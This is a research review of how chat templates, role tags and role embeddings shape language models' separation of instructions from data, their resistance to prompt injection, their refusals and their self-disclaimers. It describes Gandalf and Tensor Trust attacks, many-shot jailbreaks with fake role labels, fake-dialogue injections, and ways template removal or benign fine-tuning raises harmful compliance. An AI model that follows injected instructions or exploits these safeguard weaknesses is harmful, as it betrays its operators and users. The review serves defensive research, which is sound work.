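The test is small, with fifty samples and ten responses to each prompt, and refusing is not clearly wrong when a system message contradicts itself. But the model received the same contradictory messages before and after tuning, so the contradiction alone doesn't explain the change from 74% to 99.2%. A simple explanation is that the model learned to react to the override sentence.

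### Harmless training, hostile tests

To rule out this kind of memorization, Wang and colleagues trained models on data that contained no attacks and then tested them on attacks. They restricted the task so that the system message is always an instruction and the user's message is always material to work on. If user messages could also give valid instructions, a failure might mean the model had missed a conflict between two instructions rather than confused the roles.

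The training set had about 2,300 examples built on 50 system instructions. GPT-4 wrote user messages that could be read either as text to apply the instruction to or as requests. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's message is "What if humans could live forever?", and the target response is "Hypothetical", which classifies the question instead of answering it.

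The test used a different domain, in which the system message set up a password check and the user's message tried to obtain the system message or gain access without the password. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which people compete to defeat such checks.

The paper calls its starting models "base" models, but they are Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, which Meta and Google had already post-trained. The experiments therefore show what further tuning adds to a chat model, but not what the first round of instruction tuning teaches. Gemma's template has no system role, so the team added one, using a tag that was new to the model.

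They trained only small additions to the matrices that produce queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its weights. So the tuning could change which tokens the model attended to, but had little direct effect on its stored knowledge.

Before tuning, Llama resisted at most 10% of the attacks in any of the four test sets. After tuning, it resisted 90% and 86% in the two Gandalf sets and 33% in each of the two Tensor Trust sets. The training data contained no attacks, so the model appeared to have become better at separating roles.

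### The kind of task as a mark of the role

Some of the remaining failures were on easy attacks. In one, the system message set a quite different task, but the tuned Llama checked grammar because the user's message asked it to. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the training set, where such requests had always come from the system.

Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. The model's outputs stayed largely the same. In the verb-listing example, it would have kept listing verbs even when the request to do so was in the user message.

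The swap changes both the tag and the order of the two contents, so the model must have been ignoring both and relying on the type of task. The paper doesn't report how many outputs changed, so it is hard to say how fully the model relied on this shortcut.

The remedy was to add swapped examples to the training set, with target responses that still did not treat the user's content as an instruction. The same request then appeared sometimes as a task and sometimes as material to work on, so the kind of task no longer predicted the role. Llama's resistance rose to 94% on both Gandalf sets, 96% on Tensor Trust attacks aimed at extracting the system message, and 72% on those aimed at gaining access.

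Longer training doesn't explain the improvement. Llama reached its best validation loss on the enlarged set after about 1,000 examples (500 steps of two examples each), while the earlier run had trained on all 2,300.

### Distance from the start of the text

With task type removed as a cue, the tag and the order of the messages still matched in every example. The next tests separated them. Real system messages often contain more than one instruction, so Wang and colleagues added general sentences about being an AI assistant and about accuracy to the system message, under the system tag.

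Llama became much more likely to follow the user's message when the sentences came before the main instruction, but the effect was much smaller when they came after it. A model that relied on the tag would have treated both versions alike.

The meaning of the added sentences might have distracted the model, so the team studied a simpler attack, in which the system message asks for "Yes" or "No" and the user's message is meant to make the reply begin with another word. This let them compare the model's scores for the three possible first words directly. Without added text, Llama resisted every attack. The first few general sentences cut the share it resisted to below 50%, and further sentences lowered it more slowly.

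They then replaced the sentences with blank filler tokens, which add distance but almost no content. The attacker's word scored higher as the filler grew longer. In a third version, they added no text and changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence.

Llama models use these numbers inside attention. They rotate each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position, so the score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ depends on the difference between the positions:

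$$s_{m,n} = q^\top R(n-m)\, k$$

Here $R$ is the rotation. Raising the main instruction's position numbers moves it farther from the start in the attention computation without changing its words. As these numbers rose, Llama again treated the instruction less and less as an instruction.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gave priority to the tokens nearest the beginning and treated everything after them about equally. When general remarks came first, the model gave the real task and the user's request about equal weight. Three different ways of adding distance produced the same pattern, which suggests that the harm did not come only from the model's unfamiliarity with large shifts in position. Ye and colleagues later found a similar pattern inside another model, where a role probe's score for "system" was lower for later tokens, whatever their tag.

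The team guesses that pretraining leaves models very good at marking the first tokens of a text, which tend to attract a lot of attention, but worse at using role tags, because templates are rare in pretraining data. Tuning would then build on the stronger of the two signals. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

### A gap in the position numbers

Adding examples with text before the main instruction reduced the position shortcut, as adding swapped examples had reduced the one before. But each such repair requires someone to find the shortcut first. Wang and colleagues instead tried to strengthen a signal that always goes with the role, by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message. If the last token of the system message has position $k$, token $t$ gets the number

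$$p_t = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t \le k \\ t + d & \text{if } t > k \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the size of the gap. Take a system message that reads "Extract verbs from input" and a user's message that begins with "Translate", in the Llama 3 format, with a gap of 512. As in the paper's own illustration, the line breaks after each role tag are left out.

| Tokens | Usual position numbers | Numbers with a gap of 512 |
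|---|---|---|
| Beginning-of-text token | 0 | 0 |
| System role tag | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Extract verbs from input | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| End-of-turn token | 8 | 8 |
| User role tag | 9–11 | 521–523 |
| Translate | 12 | 524 |

"Extract" and "verbs" are still one position apart, and "Translate" still comes right after its role tag, so each message reads normally. The distance between "Extract" and "Translate" grows from 8 positions to 520.

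The model can still use position to identify the role, and the gap makes position a more reliable guide. Under the usual numbering, position 40 can belong to the system message in one prompt and to the user's message in another. With a gap of 512 and a system message shorter than that, every position above 512 comes after the system message. If the system message were much longer, a position number alone would again be ambiguous, although the jump at the boundary would remain.

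The team compared this method with ordinary tuning and with a version that also trained the vectors of the tokens that open and close a role tag. The table gives the share of attacks that the models resisted after training on the first dataset, without the swapped examples.

| Test set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, tags trained | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, tags trained | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
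| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Training the tags' vectors changed the results by five points at most. The gap raised Llama's score on Tensor Trust extraction by 29 points and Gemma's by 22, but it lowered Llama's score on Gandalf Summarization by five. Hijacking attacks still succeeded at least half the time. In the enlarged dataset with swapped examples, gaps of 256 and 512 both did better than the alternatives when the team inserted text before the main instruction.

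Training with a gap did little measured harm to performance. On the password task with honest users, Llama's accuracy was 98% after ordinary tuning, 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with a gap of 512, while Gemma's stayed at 100%. On general instructions, the gap-trained models' outputs were at least as likely under the original Llama as those of the ordinarily tuned model. This is a rough proxy for quality, since a model scores higher if it stays close to the original.

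Developers also have to choose $d$, and the best value on the first dataset was 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. The experiments used one system message and one user message, so they don't show how to number a long conversation in which the speakers alternate.

### A vector for each role

A position gap shifts the position number of every token in the user's message. Other methods mark each token's role more explicitly, by changing the vector that represents the token. The software that assembles the prompt has a record of where each piece of text came from, so it can supply a role label for every token separately from the text. A user can't change these labels by typing a false role tag.

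False tags are a practical problem even when the software removes the real ones. In a many-shot jailbreak, a long user message contains an invented conversation in which an assistant repeatedly misbehaves, and more examples make the model more likely to continue the pattern. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) trained and tested models on versions of this attack that replaced the standard tags with made-up labels. The training worked about equally well whether or not the labels stayed the same throughout an attack.

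Role embeddings address this by adding one fixed vector to every user token and another to every assistant token. In early trials on Llama 3 with about 2,000 training examples, the model's tendency to misbehave grew more slowly with the number of invented exchanges when it was tuned with the vectors than when it was tuned the same way without them. Adding the vectors at nearly every layer worked better than adding them only at the input, but it also made the model slower to learn a harmless pattern in a sequence of numbers, which suggests that the vectors weakened learning from examples in general.

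Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, let the model learn the vectors during instruction tuning. Their method, ISE, has four of them, for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The input for a token $x$ with role $h$ is the sum of two vectors:

$$e = E_{\text{token}}[x] + E_{\text{role}}[h]$$

For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, this adds only 16,384 weights. The team marks every token because a template puts role information on only a few, and the influence of that information may fade over a long document.

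They tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instruction data and tested it on documents with hidden instructions. The model ignored the hidden instructions 50.8% of the time when plain text separated the parts of the prompt, 50.6% with special tokens and 66.4% with ISE. Special tokens did no better than plain text, which agrees with the small effect that Wang and colleagues found from training the tags.

The largest gain was on an attack that imitates the structure of dialogue. The document contains a fake response to the user's request and then a new instruction, as if a new exchange had begun. The model resisted this attack 7.2% of the time with special tokens and 40.4% with ISE. It evidently could use the extra vectors to identify the fake exchange as part of the document, though it still failed most of the time.

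ISE slightly lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests general requests, from 72.7% with special tokens to 72.1%. When the training data included attacks, resistance to similar attacks was already 99.2% with special tokens alone, so ISE could add almost nothing. It helped more when Wu and colleagues moved the attacks to new places in the document, raising resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. They acknowledge that they tested only single exchanges and that the method gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

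### Rotating the data tokens

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replace the added vector with a rotation to distinguish instructions from data. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. For data tokens, the model splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$.

Suppose a word has the vector (3, 1) in a toy model with two numbers per vector. If ISE has learned (0.5, −0.5) as its vector for data, it adds this to the word inside a document, giving (3.5, 0.5), which is still close to the original. ASIDE instead rotates (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at right angles to the original. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights. The model learns to work with the rotated vectors during instruction tuning.

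The team took six pretrained models with no post-training and tuned them on ordinary instruction data without attacks. For comparison, they tuned the same models with ISE and, separately, with special tokens plus a written explanation of which part of the prompt was data. In their main test, they placed an unrelated request either among the instructions or in the data. The separation score is the share of requests the model ignores in the data, out of those it carries out as instructions. A model that carried out 600 requests as instructions and ignored 480 of them as data would score 80%.

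| Model | Special tokens | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

On all six models, ASIDE scored between 12.3 and 44.1 points higher than special tokens. The largest gain, for Mistral 7B, is also the most doubtful. With ASIDE, that model became worse at following requests placed among its instructions, carrying out only 25% of them against 45% with special tokens, so its score rests on fewer cases. Llama 3.1 8B's rate also fell, from 70% to 63%. The other four models lost nothing on this measure, and quality on general requests changed by less than three points for all the models in the table.

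Instructions hidden in ordinary documents succeeded 14.7% of the time on average with special tokens and 4.9% with ASIDE. ASIDE helped less against users who openly tried to override the system message, and on one of the four benchmarks it didn't help at all.

To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and gave the hidden requests the unrotated vectors that instructions have. The model then carried out the requests almost twice as often. The words, their places in the prompt and the model's weights stayed the same, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison between two separately trained models.

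### Conflicting results for added vectors

ISE did much worse in these experiments than in the original ones. The results conflict most clearly for Llama 2 13B, which both teams tested on the same kinds of hidden instructions. Wu and colleagues report a gain of almost 16 points over special tokens, while Zverev and colleagues found a gain of about one point, less than the variation between their runs. Zverev and colleagues used a stronger baseline, whose prompt explained in words which part was data. They also used newer training responses and chose the training settings separately for each method. Any of these changes could account for part of the difference.

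A further reason may be that a network can easily subtract or ignore the vector ISE adds, since it is the same for all data tokens. Results from linear probes are consistent with this. At the input, a probe could tell instructions from data perfectly in both ISE and ASIDE models. In later layers, its accuracy on the ISE model dropped to about the level of a model with special tokens alone, while its accuracy on the ASIDE model stayed higher.

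Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) propose a different cause in *Origin Is All You Need*. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard size. If the token vectors grow during training and the role vector doesn't, the role makes up a smaller part of the rescaled sum.

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a separately learned role vector at every layer, so the role signal doesn't have to persist from the input through the later layers. They gave three base models the same training, which included attacks, and varied only how they marked the roles. All the methods stopped nearly every handwritten attack, so they compared the methods using an automated search that uses the model's weights to find a string of tokens that breaks its defenses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

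| Model | Special tokens | ISE | Role vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |

ISE was better than special tokens on the two larger models and worse on the smallest. Marking every layer was best on all three. The Qwen results also support the idea that vector size matters. Qwen's internal vectors are larger, and the method worked well on it only after the pair made the initial role vectors five times as large. But because the training data included attacks, the models may have learned some of their resistance as a reaction to suspicious text, a confound that Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid.

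### Later use

Researchers have continued to use ISE despite the mixed results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines ISE with new special tokens to mark five levels of authority in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Zhang and colleagues keep the added vector, multiply it by a strength that the model learns, and also act on attention itself. Their software labels each token as system text, the model's own output, user text or untrusted data. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ then gets an extra term that depends only on their labels:

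$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $B$ is a table of sixteen learned numbers. Most start at zero, but the entries that apply when the model's output or user text attends to untrusted data start at a large negative value. A value of −5, for example, would divide the untrusted token's weight by about 148 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The same table applies in every layer, so the label keeps its effect even if the added vector becomes faint.

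The paper reports attack success rates near zero on four datasets, three of them unlike the training data, and says the trained model answers general requests about as well as the original. However, its training examples of attacks label only the hidden instruction as untrusted and treat the surrounding document as permitted text. When an application retrieves a web page, nothing marks which sentence is the attack, so the application would have to label the whole page as untrusted. The model would then make less use of the parts it needs.

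The paper compares ten published defenses, but not ISE or ASIDE, and Kariyappa and Suh didn't test ASIDE either. The evidence for ASIDE's rotation therefore still comes mainly from its developers' experiments, which cover single exchanges and two labels. A chat model would need at least one more label, for its own earlier replies.

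## Tests that remove or change the chat template

Some tests change only the prompt format of one finished model, whereas training experiments compare models that learned from different data. A researcher sends the same question in the model's native template and in a different format, then compares the outputs. The weights and the question stay the same, so any consistent difference comes from the format.

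The researcher can leave out the template, so the model receives only "What is 1+1?". The researcher can also replace the template with another model's format, such as the plain-text headings "### Instruction:" and "### Response:" from Alpaca, a chat model that Stanford researchers built in 2023, or keep the native template and delete one component, such as the role tags.

The Gemma Team warned that leaving out the template would very likely give worse results. Later tests support this for some outcomes and contradict it for others. Without its template, a model might solve a problem correctly but fail to stop afterwards, or stop properly but comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

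### Task accuracy

The chat template can lower scores on mathematics. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) needed a reliable prompt format for *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, a study of what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers. Their prompt asked for only the final answer, inside a typesetting command that draws a box, so that a grading program could find it. It included one solved example, "What is 1+1?" with a boxed 2, and the software cut off every reply after 50 tokens.

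On a sample of 200 problems, all six tuned models scored lower with the template than without it. The table also gives results for a test on 10,000 problems, in which the templated version presented the solved example as an earlier exchange between user and assistant.

| Model | 200 problems, no template | 200 problems, template | 10,000 problems, no template | 10,000 problems, template with earlier exchange |
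|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 34.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 18.8% |

In the smaller test, Qwen3-8B's loss amounts to one problem and Qwen2.5-3B's to four, but the other losses are too large to dismiss. Westerhoff and colleagues do not explain them. A few extra tokens seem unlikely to have removed Qwen3-32B's ability to do mathematics, and the larger test suggests that they didn't. When the solved example was given as an earlier exchange in that test, Qwen3-32B did much better with its template than without it, and Llama's gap almost disappeared. The wording and the grading program also differed between the two formats in the larger test, so its smaller gaps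 mean little.

The form of the answers is a likely explanation. The plain-text prompt ends with "Answer:", and in the solved example a box immediately follows it, so the model only has to continue the pattern. In the template, a closing marker and the opening of the assistant's turn come between "Answer:" and the reply, so the model starts a new message, perhaps with some explanation, and may reach the 50-token limit before it writes the box.

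The results from another of the team's prompts also fit this account. When the prompt used the template but included no solved example, 91% of Qwen3-8B's replies had no box, and the model scored 5%. When the researchers wrote the start of each reply, every reply had a box and the score rose to 32%.

How much the template lowers a model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt. On the easiest problems in a second set, the template cut Qwen3-8B's score from 39.7% to 9.9% when the prompt had no solved example, but only from 73.8% to 71.6% when it had one. Scores also depend on the token limit. Without any template, Qwen3-32B solved 5.6% of the hardest problems within 50 tokens and 37% within 1,024. A test with a short limit therefore measures how soon a model gives an answer as well as how good it is at mathematics.

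In *CaLLM*, Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) ran the tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on two collections of tasks, once with Gemma's own turn markers and once with the Alpaca format, and kept everything else the same. The first collection has eight tasks, including classification, summarization, code and arithmetic. The model did at least as well with the Alpaca format on every task, averaging 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 with Gemma's format.

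On the second collection, of nineteen dialogue tasks, the two formats had almost equal average scores, 0.34 for Alpaca and 0.35 for the native format, but scores on individual tasks differed widely. With the native format, free-text tasks scored 0.4 to 0.8 lower, and tasks that involve choosing an option scored higher by about as much. These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they can change a good deal with a reply's length and phrasing even if its content stays the same.

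Results like these have changed how some developers report scores. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, gives the higher of the scores with and without the template for each model and task, because some tuned models occasionally do better without it. This avoids penalizing models for a formatting mismatch, but readers can't tell from the published score which format produced it.

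Comparisons between models may be less sensitive to the template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely the preferences of Qwen2.5 models match a reference ordering. The template made the preference margins of two tuned models much larger, but the tuned model ranked above its base model at every size, with or without the template. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used models' replies to detect which models are related. Leaving out the templates made detection 1 to 3% more accurate, which is less than the variation between their runs.

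In other cases, removing the template clearly hurts performance. Westerhoff and colleagues found that on arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave an answer when it received the template, but began to reason and ran out of tokens when it received the plain prompt. In an older example, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7b-chat on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The model solved 20.3% of them with its instruction tags and 15.3% with a minimal plain-text format. With Alpaca's wording, it solved 20.6% when the tags surrounded the text and 9.1% when they didn't. The Alpaca comparison is cleaner because only the tags differ.

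### Stopping at the end of the answer

In post-training, a model practises ending its turn almost entirely inside the template, so it might stop less reliably without it. Accuracy tests can easily miss this. A model that correctly answers "2", then invents another question and answers that too, gets full marks if the grading program reads only the first answer.

Westerhoff and colleagues had to deal with this possibility. Their plain-text prompt contains the same block of text twice, once for the solved example and once for the real problem, and a model may then write a third block with an unfinished box. Their grading program normally reads the last box in a reply, so they cut each reply after its first complete box. They don't report how often models kept writing like this, and the 50-token limit would have hidden many such cases.

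For multiple-choice questions, the same team compared the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model generated no text and never had to stop. A proper test of stopping would let the model write freely and record whether it generates an end-of-turn token when the answer is complete. The accuracy comparisons above don't include this measurement, so they don't show whether a model that can still do mathematics without the template also still stops at the right point.

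### How the model speaks about itself

Tuned models often answer questions about themselves with a disclaimer, such as saying that an AI has no feelings. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested how much of this behavior comes from the weights and how much from the template. The test used eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion weights. Each base model received the prompts as plain text, and each tuned model received them both as plain text and in its template. Comparing the two models on plain text isolates the effect of post-training, and comparing the tuned model's two formats isolates the effect of the template.

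The forty prompts fell into four groups of ten. The first group invited the model to refer to itself, for instance by asking what happens computationally as it generates its response. The second made unusual requests, such as explaining what the model is to an alien species with no concept of software. The third let the model write anything, and the fourth asked factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works.

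Each model generated ten responses to each prompt in each condition, for a total of 9,600 responses of up to 500 tokens each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored the strength of self-reference in each response from 0 to 2 and marked whether it contained a disclaimer, whether it claimed experience, as in "I feel" or "I wonder", and whether the text was broken. Maczan scored 87 responses by hand and agreed with Claude perfectly on disclaimers and closely on self-reference, but reports no agreement figure for claims of experience.

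| Measure | Base model, plain text | Tuned model, plain text | Tuned model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers, self-reference prompts | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience, self-reference prompts | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference score, self-reference prompts | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Self-reference score, unusual prompts | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| Self-reference score, free prompts | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
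| Self-reference score, factual prompts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All eight tuned models gave disclaimers more often and claimed experience less often with the chat template than without it. When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B replied with the template that, as a language model, it has no feelings. Without the template, it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

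Disclaimers rose by 41 points from the base models to the templated ones, but 24 of those points were already present in the tuned models on plain text. More than half of the increase therefore came from the tuned weights alone, so calling the template a switch, as Maczan does, is too strong for disclaimers. The word fits claims of experience better, since they fell from 15% to 1%.

The template mattered least on prompts that invited self-reference, where the tuned models on plain text scored about halfway between the base models and the tuned models with the template. They covered only a fifth of that gap on the unusual prompts and less than a tenth on the free ones. This may be because, without an open assistant turn to show that the assistant is speaking, a request to address an alien species could be the start of a story, and an open invitation to write could lead to any kind of document.

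On plain text, the tuned models claimed experience nearly three times as often as the base models did, so removing the template also didn't simply make them behave like their base models. Post-training had made them more likely to talk about themselves, and without the template, fewer of their statements about themselves were disclaimers.

The study didn't run the base models with a template, so it can't show whether the markers would have the same effect on models that weren't trained on them. Some templates also insert a default system message, which may describe the model as an assistant. Maczan doesn't say whether the templates in the study did this. If they did, part of the effect may come from that message rather than the turn markers.

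### Reproducing the disclaimers by steering

For three of the tuned models, Maczan looked for a direction in the activations that would have the same effect as the template. Maczan took the templated responses to the self-reference prompts and subtracted the average middle-layer activations of responses without a disclaimer from the average of those with one. At every generated token, Maczan added twice this direction to steer the model toward disclaimers, or subtracted the same amount to steer it away. The table gives the share of responses with a disclaimer.

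| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

On plain text, adding the direction brought Llama and Gemma to almost exactly their templated rates and took Qwen above its own. This shows that the direction is enough to produce disclaimers, but not that the template works through it, because Maczan derived the direction from the content of the responses and didn't trace how the template would activate it. Maczan also computed and tested the direction on the same ten prompts.

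The usable range of strengths was narrow. A multiplier of 1 had little effect. Under 1% of responses were broken at 2, but 15% were broken at 3 and all were broken at 6.

As a control, Maczan added a random direction of the same length. This made little difference in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's rate of disclaimers by 25 points, more than the 10-point drop from subtracting the real direction. That 10-point drop is therefore poor evidence that the direction is specific to disclaimers. The 30-point rise from adding the real direction is better evidence, because adding the random one lowered the rate.

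The template seems to have two partly separate effects, encouraging disclaimers and suppressing claims of experience. If it changed a single internal setting, the direction for disclaimers should be roughly opposite to the direction for claims of experience. Maczan measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites, and found values from 0.17 to 0.44. Subtracting the disclaimer direction also left claims of experience mostly unchanged. Steering toward claims of experience worked in Llama and Gemma but failed in Qwen, which made too few such claims to give a clean direction.

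Two other measurements are consistent with these results but are weaker evidence. Linear probes on the middle layer detected disclaimers with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Maczan also averaged each condition's activations into a single point. On average, the point for the tuned model on plain text lay 38% of the way from the base model's point to the point for the tuned model with its template. These averages include every difference between the conditions, so they provide little evidence about disclaimers in particular.

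### Refusing harmful requests

The evidence on refusal mostly supports the Gemma Team's warning. Lyu and colleagues wrote 400 direct requests for harmful help, sent them to Llama-2-7b-chat, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The model gave a fully harmful answer to 2.75% of the requests with its instruction tags and to 11.75% in the minimal plain-text format. With Alpaca's wording, the rates were 4.75% inside the tags and 16.25% without them.

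In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed components of the template separately. They tested three small tuned models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In one version they deleted the tokens that mark the start of the text and the ends of turns, in another they deleted the markers that identify user and assistant, and in a third they sent the request with no template. The table gives the share of requests that led to harmful answers.

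| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Boundary tokens removed | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| Role markers removed | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Bare request | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Every deletion made every model more compliant, and removing the role markers increased compliance more than removing the boundary tokens. The boundary tokens include the one that opens the whole text, so the boundary-token row doesn't isolate the effect of turn endings. The differences for Gemma are small, at six points or less.

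Llama was the only model that refused less each time more of the template was removed. Qwen answered 48.8% of the harmful requests when the template had no role markers but 32.1% when there was no template, and Gemma's results followed the same order. A partial template may be more unusual for these models than plain text, which appeared throughout their pretraining.

A low score may also mean that the model ignored the bare request and continued with unrelated text, because the benchmark counts harmful answers, not refusals. On SORRY-Bench, a second collection of harmful requests, plain-text prompts raised compliance by 4 to 9 points in all three models.

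### Training in one format and testing in another

If a behaviour is tied to a format, further training in one format should change it less when the model is used in another. Lyu and colleagues tested this in 2024 because developers had found that tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. They tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K in each of five formats and tested each resulting model in all five. The table shows some of the results. "Tags" means the model's instruction tags with no system message, and the safety prompt is a system message that Meta recommended for this model.

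| Training format | Test format | GSM8K problems solved | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Plain text | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| No further training | Tags | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No further training | Tags and safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 33.0% | 40.1% |
| Plain text | Tags | 31.9% | 7.8% |
| Tags | Tags | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Tags | Tags and safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |
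| Tags and safety prompt | Tags and safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |

After training on plain text, the model was almost as good at mathematics with the tags as without them. The training weakened its refusals much less when the tags were present. It answered 40.1% of the harmful requests in plain text and 7.8% with the tags.

But improvements in mathematics didn't always transfer between formats. A model trained with Alpaca's wording and no tags solved 34.0% of the problems in that format but 6.1% in the minimal plain-text format, well below the 15.3% it had solved before training. Neither format contains Llama's special markers, so a model can come to depend on ordinary wording much as it can on a chat template.

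Lyu and colleagues recommend training without the safety prompt and adding it at deployment. In the table, this kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and held harmful answers to 1.1%. Using the safety prompt in both training and deployment raised them to 18.1%. A plausible reason is that this trained the model to give helpful answers right after the safety prompt, which weakened the prompt's connection to refusal.

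Budathoki and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to each token. They trained the students on harmless instructions, either in the chat template or as plain text, and tested all the students in the template.

Before distillation, Llama 3.2 3B answered 12.2% of the HarmBench requests. It answered 39.8% after training with the template and 29.8% after training without it. For Qwen2.5 3B, the rate rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the template and stayed at 17.8% without it. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with the template and to 19.2% without it.

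The team also computed a refusal direction for each student and original model, defined as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the student's direction and the original model's was at least 0.97 after training on plain text but only 0.53 to 0.75 after training with the template.

Plain-text training also taught the students less, at least when they were tested with the template. Llama's score for matching reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 after plain-text training and to 29.0 after templated training. Part of the protection may come from this weaker learning. Budathoki and colleagues reply that a Llama model they tuned conventionally with the template scored higher than the plain-text student and still gave fewer harmful answers. But the two models were trained by different methods, so the comparison doesn't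 rule out this explanation.

The damage also carried over to prompts without the chat template. When the researchers sent the SORRY-Bench requests as plain text, the Gemma student trained with the template answered 71.5% of them, up from 19.9% before distillation.

Deleting components gave mixed results for the students. The Llama student trained with the template gave harmful answers to 39.8% of the HarmBench requests in the full template, 25.8% without boundary tokens and 24.8% without role markers. For bare requests, the rate was again 39.8%. The Gemma and Qwen students became more compliant when either component was missing. Of these results, only the two drops in the Llama student's rate fit the idea that the new compliance depended on the exact template used in training.

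Leaving the template out of further training can also do harm. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which trained tuned models on single factual sentences, reports that doing so without a template "strongly degraded" their ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore wrapped every sentence as a user message and never used the assistant's turn. The distilled students may have fared better because their training data still included answers to instructions, even without the markers.

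### A skill tied to the template or a skill disturbed

A model may do worse without its chat template for two reasons. The skill being tested may depend on the template, as when a model uses only the role tags to identify the request it should answer or refuse. Or the model may still have the skill but use it less well because the prompt is unlike anything in post-training. Removing the template both takes away the information in its markers and makes the prompt unfamiliar, so a lower score fits either explanation.

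The reverse problem arises when a model does better without the template. The mathematics results show that Qwen3-8B scored poorly in one templated format largely because it failed to put its answers in a box. It had the ability to solve the problems, and showed it when given the start of the reply.

Qwen2.5's refusals are harder to explain by lost information alone. The model gave fewer harmful answers to bare requests, which also lack role markers, than to requests in a template missing only those markers. This could be because the damaged template was less familiar to the model than a bare request. The model may also have given fewer harmful answers to bare requests because it continued some of them with unrelated text.

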